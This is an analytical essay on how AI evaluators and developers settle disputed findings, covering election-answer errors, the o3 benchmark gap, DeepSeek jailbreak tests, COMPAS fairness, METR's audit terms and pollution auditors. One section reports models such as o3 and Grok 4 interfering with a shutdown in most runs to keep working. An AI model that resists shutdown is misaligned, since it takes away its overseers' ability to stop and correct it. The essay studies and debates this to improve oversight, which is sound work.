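A description of the conditions isn't enough if the evaluator has thrown away the results. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection of tests, and tried to reconstruct a past claim from the evidence stored with each. They succeeded for only 14. The other 110 often came with working code, but lacked records such as the models' original answers or the grader's decisions. Anyone could run those tests again, but as Qin and Tong point out, a new run only shows how a model performs now. If the score differs, nobody can tell whether the original evaluator made a mistake. Qin and Tong studied one collection at one moment, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

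### The test of chatbots' election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of what AI services tell voters. Gardner (2026) describes the method in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions covered 63 close races, and the researchers had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

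In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude did worst on these questions, with one answer in three wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. This is plausible, because Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a system prompt and an election banner on Claude.ai, the consumer site. The banner sends people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. Anthropic also reported that two of its models had searched the web for 92%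 and 95% of its test questions about the midterms. A model without web search must rely on its training data, which may predate the current rules.

But Claude could evidently search the web in at least part of the nonprofit's test. Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) reports that 147 of Claude's answers quoted surveys by Wedgewood Polls, which first appeared in June 2026 and later admitted to fabricating data. The AI services mostly got the figures from websites that collect polls. Those answers don't show whether search was on for the questions about voting rules. A banner also wouldn't have corrected a wrong deadline, but it would have given the voter a better source beside it.

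The nonprofit told NPR that it got comparable results on the web interface. That was the right retest to run, and if the results were close, Anthropic's objection explains little of the error rate. To judge how close they were, readers need the number of questions, the dates and the error rate on each interface. The dates matter because the product was changing. The nonprofit began collecting answers on 24 July, and on 14 October Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) announced that the company had continued to strengthen its election safeguards. The fairest comparison would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day.

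Anthropic had reported in April that two models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts. These figures don't contradict the nonprofit's result, because Anthropic was checking whether the models refused harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones. A model can help with a legitimate request and still get the deadline wrong.

AI companies made the same objection in 2024, when the news organisation Proof News and a research lab asked experts to rate more than 130 answers from five models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes Meta's reply that Llama 2, the model tested, was for developers and that the public would use a different product, Meta AI. Proof News then put six of its questions to each of four consumer chatbots. Its follow-up, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, reports that, as their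 makers had predicted, Meta AI and Gemini now sent people elsewhere for information instead of giving inaccurate answers.

The ChatGPT and Claude chatbots gave some better answers than they had through the API, but never directed users to the voting sites their companies had promised to link to. Claude correctly stated that Nevada allows people to register on election day, then linked to a website that doesn't exist. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for delaying its election prompt. So the objection was largely right about Meta and Google, but only partly right about OpenAI and Anthropic. The retest asked each chatbot six questions, which was enough to show that a promised link was missing but far too few to estimate an error rate.

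The 2026 dispute was also only partly resolved. Anthropic had a fair point about the test conditions, but it doesn't seem to have shown that voters using its website got much better answers. The API result matters either way, because other companies build products on the API and voters may use those products without knowing which model is answering. The nonprofit could avoid most of the argument next time by reporting a separate error rate for each interface.

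### The gap between two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. An outside group later repeated the test.

People soon objected to the circumstances of the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, and admitted to not having explained the relationship clearly enough. OpenAI had run the test itself on problems it had paid for, though none of this showed that the score was wrong.

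Epoch published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported a score of about 10% and noted that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version in December. Epoch said the difference from OpenAI's result might also have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

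Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because 15 percentage points on sets of this size is about four times what sampling error would typically produce. The change of problems probably can't explain all of it either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included all of the original 180, o3 would have scored 15.5% with those 45 answers even if it had failed every added problem.

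Some evidence supports the other explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning test, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview. But *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, quotes Epoch on a similar disagreement about o3-mini, a smaller model. A prerelease version is less likely to explain that disagreement, so OpenAI's harness or computing budget may have contributed to both gaps.

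Epoch's retest showed roughly what the released model could do in an ordinary setup, which was more useful to customers than knowing why the scores differed. The retest couldn't explain the difference because outsiders couldn't run the December version in OpenAI's harness. Both scores may have been accurate for the system each side tested. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by publishing the details it now asks evaluators to disclose.

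The benchmark had faults that neither side had raised. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the group addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar. By then Claude Fable 5 was scoring 87% on the main set, and the argument over o3 was no longer relevant.

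Epoch's handling of two earlier errors is a good example for other evaluators. In January 2026 it found a fault in its automatic grader for one problem, so it regraded the models' existing answers. For another problem, the question itself was wrong, so the old answers were useless and Epoch reran the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. An evaluator that keeps its transcripts can settle many scoring disputes without rerunning the model.

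### US government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

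Eric Hartford, a developer who fine-tunes open models, called the report a political attack and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI's figures don't depend on finding either, so his complaint is about what readers might infer. A more useful objection is that CAISI tested the models under different conditions. It ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. It had to reach the closed American models through their makers' services, presumably with those companies' safeguards in place.

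The jailbreak result is therefore sound for people who download DeepSeek's weights, because they get what CAISI tested, but it is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's app. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American ones, is fairer than comparing it with GPT-5, because a tester can run both DeepSeek and gpt-oss without a company's filters.

Anyone can repeat part of CAISI's work, since the weights and many of the benchmarks are public. CAISI built some of the other benchmarks privately, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers but also prevents critics from checking them. Epoch's test of a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, shows how to answer an objection about the servers. Epoch used an American hosting company for data security, then checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. The host often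 returned errors, so Epoch tested a random sample of 100 problems and retried each until it finished. Sampling made the score less precise, but the retries avoided counting the host's failures against the model.

CAISI and DeepSeek do not appear to have agreed on a retest, and one would be hard to arrange because DeepSeek has little reason to regard CAISI as neutral. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American leadership and warned against relying on foreign AI. OpenAI, whose models were among those CAISI used for comparison, also works with CAISI on testing and has called for the government to strengthen it. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a repeat by an institute in a country with no leading AI company would probably persuade more people than another American test.

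### Whether two results really differ

Suppose an evaluator sees a model fail in 30 of 100 runs, and the developer repeats the test and sees 18 failures in 100. Before arguing about harnesses, the two sides should check whether chance could explain the difference.

A two-proportion test compares the gap with the differences chance would produce if the true failure rate were the same for both. Together they saw 48 failures in 200 runs, or 24%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance difference, is √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.060. Dividing the observed gap of 0.12 by the standard error gives z ≈ 1.99, just above the usual cutoff of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large slightly less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator might announce that the developer must have changed something.

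This calculation assumes that all 100 runs were independent. But evaluators often write fewer prompts and run each several times. If each side writes 25 prompts and runs each four times, the runs of a difficult prompt will tend to fail together, so each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would.

The correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the variance grows 2.5-fold, so each side's 100 runs give about as much precision as 40 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 0.095, and z falls to about 1.26. A gap this large would now appear by chance about one time in five.

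The choice of prompts can reverse this conclusion. The correction applies if the two sides wrote their prompts separately, because one side may have written harder ones. If both used the same 25 prompts, each prompt's difficulty affects both results equally and cancels out of the comparison. With the same correlation, z would then be about 2.8, which is strong evidence that something other than chance differed, at least on those prompts. The evaluator can therefore make a retest much more informative just by giving the developer its exact prompts.

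A retest can also be too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 18%, each side would need about 200 separately written prompts run once each, or about 125 run four times each. A developer that runs only 50 prompts and finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the rates are the same. A significant difference would show that the test conditions affected the result, but not which side's conditions were better.

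### Terms for a retest both sides would accept

To keep the version fixed, the developer should preserve the model along with the filters and system prompt that the evaluator tested. If the model searches the web, the operator should also save the pages it retrieved, because they could change between runs, for example if a state corrects its voting website. A developer that has already replaced the model can still dispute the finding, but it can't use a new version's score to prove that the old score was wrong.

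Two sides that prefer different harnesses can agree to run both on the same prompts, with the same budget unless the budget is in dispute. In the example above, if the evaluator's harness again produces 30% failures and the developer's 18%, both original reports were accurate, and the two sides still have to decide which harness is closer to the way people use the model. If both harnesses now produce 30%, the developer's first result probably came from something other than its harness, such as its grading.

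Before anyone runs the test, the evaluator and the developer should write down what counts as a failure, how to treat refusals and network errors, how many prompts to use, and which results would make each side change its public statement. For instance, the evaluator could promise to withdraw its figure if the failure rate on its own harness was below 20%, and the developer could promise to withdraw its objection if the rate was above 25% on both harnesses. Between those limits, they could publish the new figures and leave the finding marked as disputed.

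Both sides should receive every transcript, including those from failed or abandoned runs, so that either can regrade them. Otherwise, the losing side could blame the grader and reopen the dispute.

Neither side should control the operator. An operator paid by the developer can still be suitable if the contract protects the result. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and stated that it publishes all results regardless of performance. It would be better for the auditor and developer to split the fee. The operator should also keep some prompts secret from both sides, since the developer could otherwise train the model or adjust its filters to pass the known ones.

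These terms cost little compared with a full audit, and most of them could go into the original evaluation contract, before either side knows which result it will want to defend. If the two sides can't agree on any result that would change their minds, they probably disagree about what the test means, and running it again won't settle the dispute.

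## When both sides accept the figures but not the conclusion

*Machine Bias* (2016), by the American news organisation ProPublica, argued that COMPAS, software that courts were using to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, was biased against black people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for black and white defendants. Both sides were looking at much the same figures, and both were largely right about them.

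### How COMPAS could be fair by one measure and unfair by another

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts for 7,214 defendants, with medium and high scores grouped as "higher risk". The percentages below follow from those counts.

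| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Non-reoffenders whom COMPAS scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe relied on the second row, where the two groups are close. ProPublica relied on the last two, where they are far apart. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the four rows are connected:

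FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of defendants with a higher-risk score who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose the software has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the software flags 325 of them. Since 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it must flag about 542 people in total, including 217 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4. The software flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 433 people in total, so it wrongly flags 173 of the 600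 who don't reoffend, or 29%.

The software is equally predictive for both groups, yet someone in the first group who won't reoffend is much more likely to get a bad score than someone like them in the second. Removing this inequality would create another, because reducing the first group's false positive rate to 29% without changing the positive predictive value would mean missing 57% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 35% of the other group's.

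Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, three conditions can't all hold: a given score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in both groups, reoffenders get the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders get the same average score in both groups.

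Northpointe made a version of this argument when it called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. But base rates don't explain the whole gap. If PPV and FNR had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

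### Which objections the data could settle

Several of Northpointe's objections had factual answers. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded that four of 10,985 records in one analysis contained overlapping dates, but said that removing them wouldn't change the results. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. When ProPublica counted only high scores, black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get a high score, up from about twice as likely when medium scores were included.

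Northpointe's main objection was that the error rates ProPublica had emphasised were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. This makes sense for a judge, who knows the score but not who will reoffend, and wants to know what the score implies. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of a wrong score. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

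The two measures are easy to confuse, even for people who have spent months on them. In the same reply, ProPublica wrote that 45% of higher-risk black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of higher-risk white defendants. Those are actually the shares of non-reoffenders who got a higher-risk score. The figures that match ProPublica's wording are the shares of higher-risk defendants who didn't reoffend, which were 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, and these favour Northpointe.

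Agreed figures can also be wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, but with the corrected base rate, the identity implies that about 52% of defendants rated higher-risk reoffended, not 61%. The error therefore distorted Northpointe's preferred measure more, but the two measures still conflict after the correction.

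Even after confirming both sides' calculations, an arbitrator would still have had to choose a standard. The choice depends on how the score is used. If a judge uses it to keep people in jail before trial, there is a strong case for limiting false positives, because each one may deprive someone of their freedom. If a county uses it to offer places in a treatment programme, it may care more about whether the people it selects are really at risk. These are decisions for a court or a legislature, and an auditor has no special authority to make them.

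AI evaluators could easily run into the same problem. Suppose a company's filter blocks requests that might help someone build a biological weapon, and an evaluator finds that it blocks a larger share of harmless requests in one language than in another. The company could reply that a blocked request is equally likely to be dangerous in either language. Both statements may be true if dangerous requests are more common in the first language.

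### Why some models avoided shutdown

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind offered a different explanation for a finding by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents. Palisade had given 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to keep working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered in 88% to 95% of runs.

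When Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%.

The DeepMind researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When they told the models that shutdown took priority and explained exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, and it didn't return when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The models also complied when the request came after they had finished the maths. The researchers concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction to follow, and that the experiment provided little evidence of self-preservation, though they didn't rule it out.

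A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, later repeated both versions. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* reports that o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Only one model was tested, and zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the findings suggest that Palisade and DeepMind both reported their results accurately.

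Their explanations were also closer than the argument over "self-preservation" suggests. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that resisted to keep pursuing their goals, and suggests that current training makes models "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. It doesn't say the models wanted to survive. The DeepMind researchers also thought the models were trying to finish the maths.

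The remaining disagreement was about how much to worry. If clear instructions solve the problem, developers can treat it as a risk of accidents and write better instructions. Someone more worried could answer that developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and that a model which disables an off switch because its instructions were ambiguous is still hard to stop. DeepMind's results are good evidence against a strong survival drive in the three models it tested, but much weaker evidence against Palisade's broader concern. DeepMind also didn't test Grok 4, which had resisted shutdown most persistently.

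Thorstad thinks Palisade's results support only modest conclusions because the results come from one study of one task in which no model could cause significant harm, and the resistance that was hardest to remove occurred mostly in one of the 13 models. This is a fair objection to using the results as evidence that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, but not to the narrower claim that some models sometimes ignore an instruction to allow shutdown.

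More experiments could at least distinguish between the explanations. The table gives simplified predictions for three tests. The first two resemble tests DeepMind ran.

| Test | The model is unsure which instruction comes first | The model is set on finishing its task | The model is set on preserving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clearly puts shutdown first | It complies | It may resist | It may resist |
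| The user asks for shutdown after the task is finished | It complies | It complies | It may resist |
| The user wants to stop another program that the task needs, without saying which instruction comes first | It may resist | It may resist | It complies |

A model could have more than one of these motives, or comply because it recognises the test. Even so, Palisade and DeepMind would probably have learned more by filling in such a table together before the experiments than by comparing interpretations afterwards.

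### Adversarial collaboration

Filling in the table together would be a first step towards an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on a test and on what each possible result would mean. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* divides the method into four steps. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather the evidence together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they favour. A neutral arbiter often keeps the records and settles arguments about the test's design.

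The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to endless critiques and replies, but he didn't expect it to change many minds. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he described designing experiments with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman, to settle a disagreement about attention. She would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, then find a plausible explanation within minutes when that result came in. Later she designed a test of his theory, and he explained away the result in the same way.

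Before a test, it is hard to see how a theory could accommodate a result it doesn't predict. Once the result is known, it is much easier to find a small change that makes the theory fit. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". People who do this aren't necessarily being dishonest, since the new explanation may be correct. Kahneman's protocol allowed for it by asking both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and by letting each propose one more experiment.

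*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) provides the best evidence on how participants view the method. It reports responses from 29 scholars in 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. None said the results had favoured their opponent. But 27 of the 29 were willing to do it again, most thought the work was better than their other research, and serious conflicts were rare.

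These answers probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. The participants were also judging the quality of their own work. They mostly described a narrower disagreement, in which each side learned when its own theory held and when the other's did. Narrowing a disagreement in this way would also be useful in an AI evaluation, even if the evaluator and the developer both kept their general views about risk.

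A much larger project tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain both when an image appeared and when it disappeared. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronised activity towards the back. Supporters of both theories agreed on the criteria for passing and failing, and *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan before the results were published. Neutral teams then tested 256 people.

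Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that the results challenged both theories. The burst when the image disappeared and the sustained synchronisation were both mostly missing. But the teams had tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and they acknowledged that theorists could revise those claims and keep the core of their theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the group declined to give a verdict and that supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The New York Times (2025) reported that the project had fallen into the kind of conflict it was meant to avoid.

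A developer could respond to a failed safety test by giving up one argument for a model's safety while still maintaining that the model is safe. If both sides agree on criteria first, readers can see which argument failed.

AI developers and outside evaluators don't appear to have completed a full adversarial collaboration over a contested finding. The closest attempt may be a project on forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked them to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither had moved much towards the other.

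Disputes about one model's behaviour should be easier to resolve, because the predictions are easier to work out. They could also take much less time than the consciousness project, which took seven years. The BlueDot participant needed only a week to run both sides' instructions. Agreeing on what the results would mean would probably take longer than running the tests, so the parties should set a deadline for reaching agreement and publish any remaining disagreements.

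### When no experiment can decide

In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, McQueen and Müller (2026) draw on their own disagreements in philosophy and physics to propose a procedure for disputes that experiments can't readily settle. One side is assigned to defend a theory and the other to criticise it.

After the critic and the defender have identified the weak points, the critic writes the strongest version of the theory, and the defender checks it. The critic then develops objections, which the defender checks for misunderstandings. The defender must answer the objections using the theory's published arguments. The collaboration succeeds if the defender concedes that the theory needs something new, or if the critic concedes that the defender has met an objection with an argument nobody had made before.

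Suppose a developer argues that its model can't sabotage safety research because it is bad at long-term planning. An evaluator would first write out the strongest version of this argument, perhaps adding that sabotage would require weeks of consistent deception. The evaluator might then object that changing a single line of code could be enough. If the developer could answer only by adding a new claim, such as that staff review every line, it would have to revise its published argument to include that claim and provide evidence for it.

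This would suit cases like METR's May review, in which METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. The exchange could produce a result without either side changing its view of the overall risk. But McQueen and Müller developed their procedure over several years, so an evaluator with a few weeks would have to choose one or two central claims.

### What a standard can settle in advance

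If Broward County's contract had required that false positive rates for black and white defendants differ by no more than five percentage points, ProPublica's figures would have shown a clear breach. Northpointe couldn't have answered by pointing to the PPV. It could have argued that the limit was a bad idea, but it should have done so before the county bought the software. The county could also have used the identity to see what it would have to give up to meet the limit.

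A standard works this way only if both sides can read it before the test. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for "High" capability may constrain the company's staff, but an outside evaluator can't use them to show that a model has reached that level.

A standard published early can still be the wrong one. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, an adversarial collaboration with an impartial referee, set 20% in advance as the level at which student support for certain restrictions would be a problem. It called this figure "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". Someone who considers 20% harmless can accept every number in the survey and still reject the conclusion. But because the researchers had committed to the figure, nobody could accuse them of choosing it after seeing a result of 21%.

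The measure may also miss what people care about. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on police as well as on defendants. If police arrested black people more readily for the same conduct, the true base rates would be closer together than those in the table. Likewise, a developer and an evaluator could agree that a model must accept shutdown in at least 990 of 1,000 test runs. If the model passed, they could still disagree about whether it would accept shutdown during important work outside a test.

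The two sides may also get a result that neither anticipated. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the model bypassed the shutdown, whereas DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance. A model that inspected the shutdown script and then complied would pass by Palisade's definition and fail by DeepMind's. If the two sides had agreed only to measure "resistance", they would discover this difference when they scored the transcripts.

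The parties can prepare for such cases by naming someone to interpret the standard and agreeing that any change to it will apply only to later tests. They can also require the evaluator to report separately whether the model met the standard and what the evaluator thinks the result means. In the COMPAS example, "the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points" and "the software is biased" would then be two statements, and Northpointe could dispute the second without casting doubt on the first.

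## Whether an evaluator that depends on the developer can hold to a finding

Agreeing on a standard before a test helps only if the evaluator is willing to report that the developer did not meet it. An evaluator may hesitate if the developer can end its access, stop paying it or sue it. METR was unusually open about some of this pressure when it explained how it had produced its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026.

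### What METR left out of its report on four companies

The report covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

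No company had a right to approve the public text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements such as OpenAI's, but also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Any company could exit silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have left, and the public would have seen a report on three companies with no sign that a fourth had taken part. Readers also can't tell whether METR started with four companies or five. The companies seem to have given up this option by the time they received the courtesy draft, a week before planned publication. But they still had it while deciding what METR could disclose, which is when a threat to leave would have been most useful.

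The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and acknowledged that this was subjective. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any note in the text.

METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim on its own initiative because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. METR said its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions.

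An evaluator with no such relationships might also drop a claim it couldn't defend. But outsiders can't know whether there were other claims that METR could have defended after another week of work, and might have pursued if it hadn't needed the company's cooperation in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour lets readers take into account that it may have been lenient. A reader who commented on METR's summary was less reassured, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

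### How the terms changed at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic. It took eleven weeks, a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The table compares the terms.

| | Four companies, February to March 2026 | Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
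|---|---|---|
| Company approval of the public text | None | None, apart from redactions |
| What the company could redact | Non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |
| Leaving before publication | Possible without public notice until the company approved disclosures | Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, two weeks before the work ended |

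The later terms are better for readers, mainly because they can see how much is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed, so the table can't replace the evidence. But it does stop a company from quietly removing the facts that an unwelcome conclusion depends on.

METR also published results that made its own estimate look less certain. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but Bot Mutiny reported that the figure behind this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Publishing the alternatives makes it harder for an evaluator to choose the number its host would prefer or the one that would attract the most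 attention.

Under the same terms, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. So an evaluator that depends on a company for access can still contradict it. But both sides agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic had just promised stronger outside assessment. The terms have not yet been tested in a harder case, such as a finding that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

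### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence about what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories had to submit an audit every year.

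Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the required measurements.

Gujarat already had rules against this. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certification. Neither rule had made the audits reliable, and the regulator trusted them so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

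The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly put about half of 473 factories under a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers linked each auditor's fee to accuracy while keeping the average fee the same. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

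Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many reported readings were just below it. Auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely and raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which corrected 50% to 70% of the understatement.

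About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for serious violations.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the problem was the old system rather than a few dishonest firms, and that replacing those firms with more principled ones might not have fixed it.

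Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each part of the new system contributed, because they introduced the parts together. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but that evidence didn't come from the random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### Evaluators that take no fees

The old auditors in Gujarat depended on fees, which METR doesn't take. METR relies mainly on donations and can't accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, had earlier written that it was open to donations from such employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding.

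METR still accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR's everyday costs would rise. It could probably cover at least some of the increase, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months (METR's *Updates*). But donations can't replace access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. For that access, METR depends on being invited to the next assessment, much as a factory's auditor depends on the factory's next fee.

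Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding fits the financial condition well, but operational dependence is harder to avoid for any evaluator that needs the company's models to do its work.

The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic has named it as one of its evaluators, but the two companies also formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Readers of a favourable report would want to know about this relationship, though it doesn't mean that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient.

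The Gujarat results apply only partly to unpaid evaluators. The Gujarat auditors and unpaid evaluators both work for companies that can decide not to have them back, and assigning evaluators to companies would weaken that pressure whether or not the company paid them. Central payment would do little for an evaluator already funded by donations, but it could help one that accepts fees from OpenAI.

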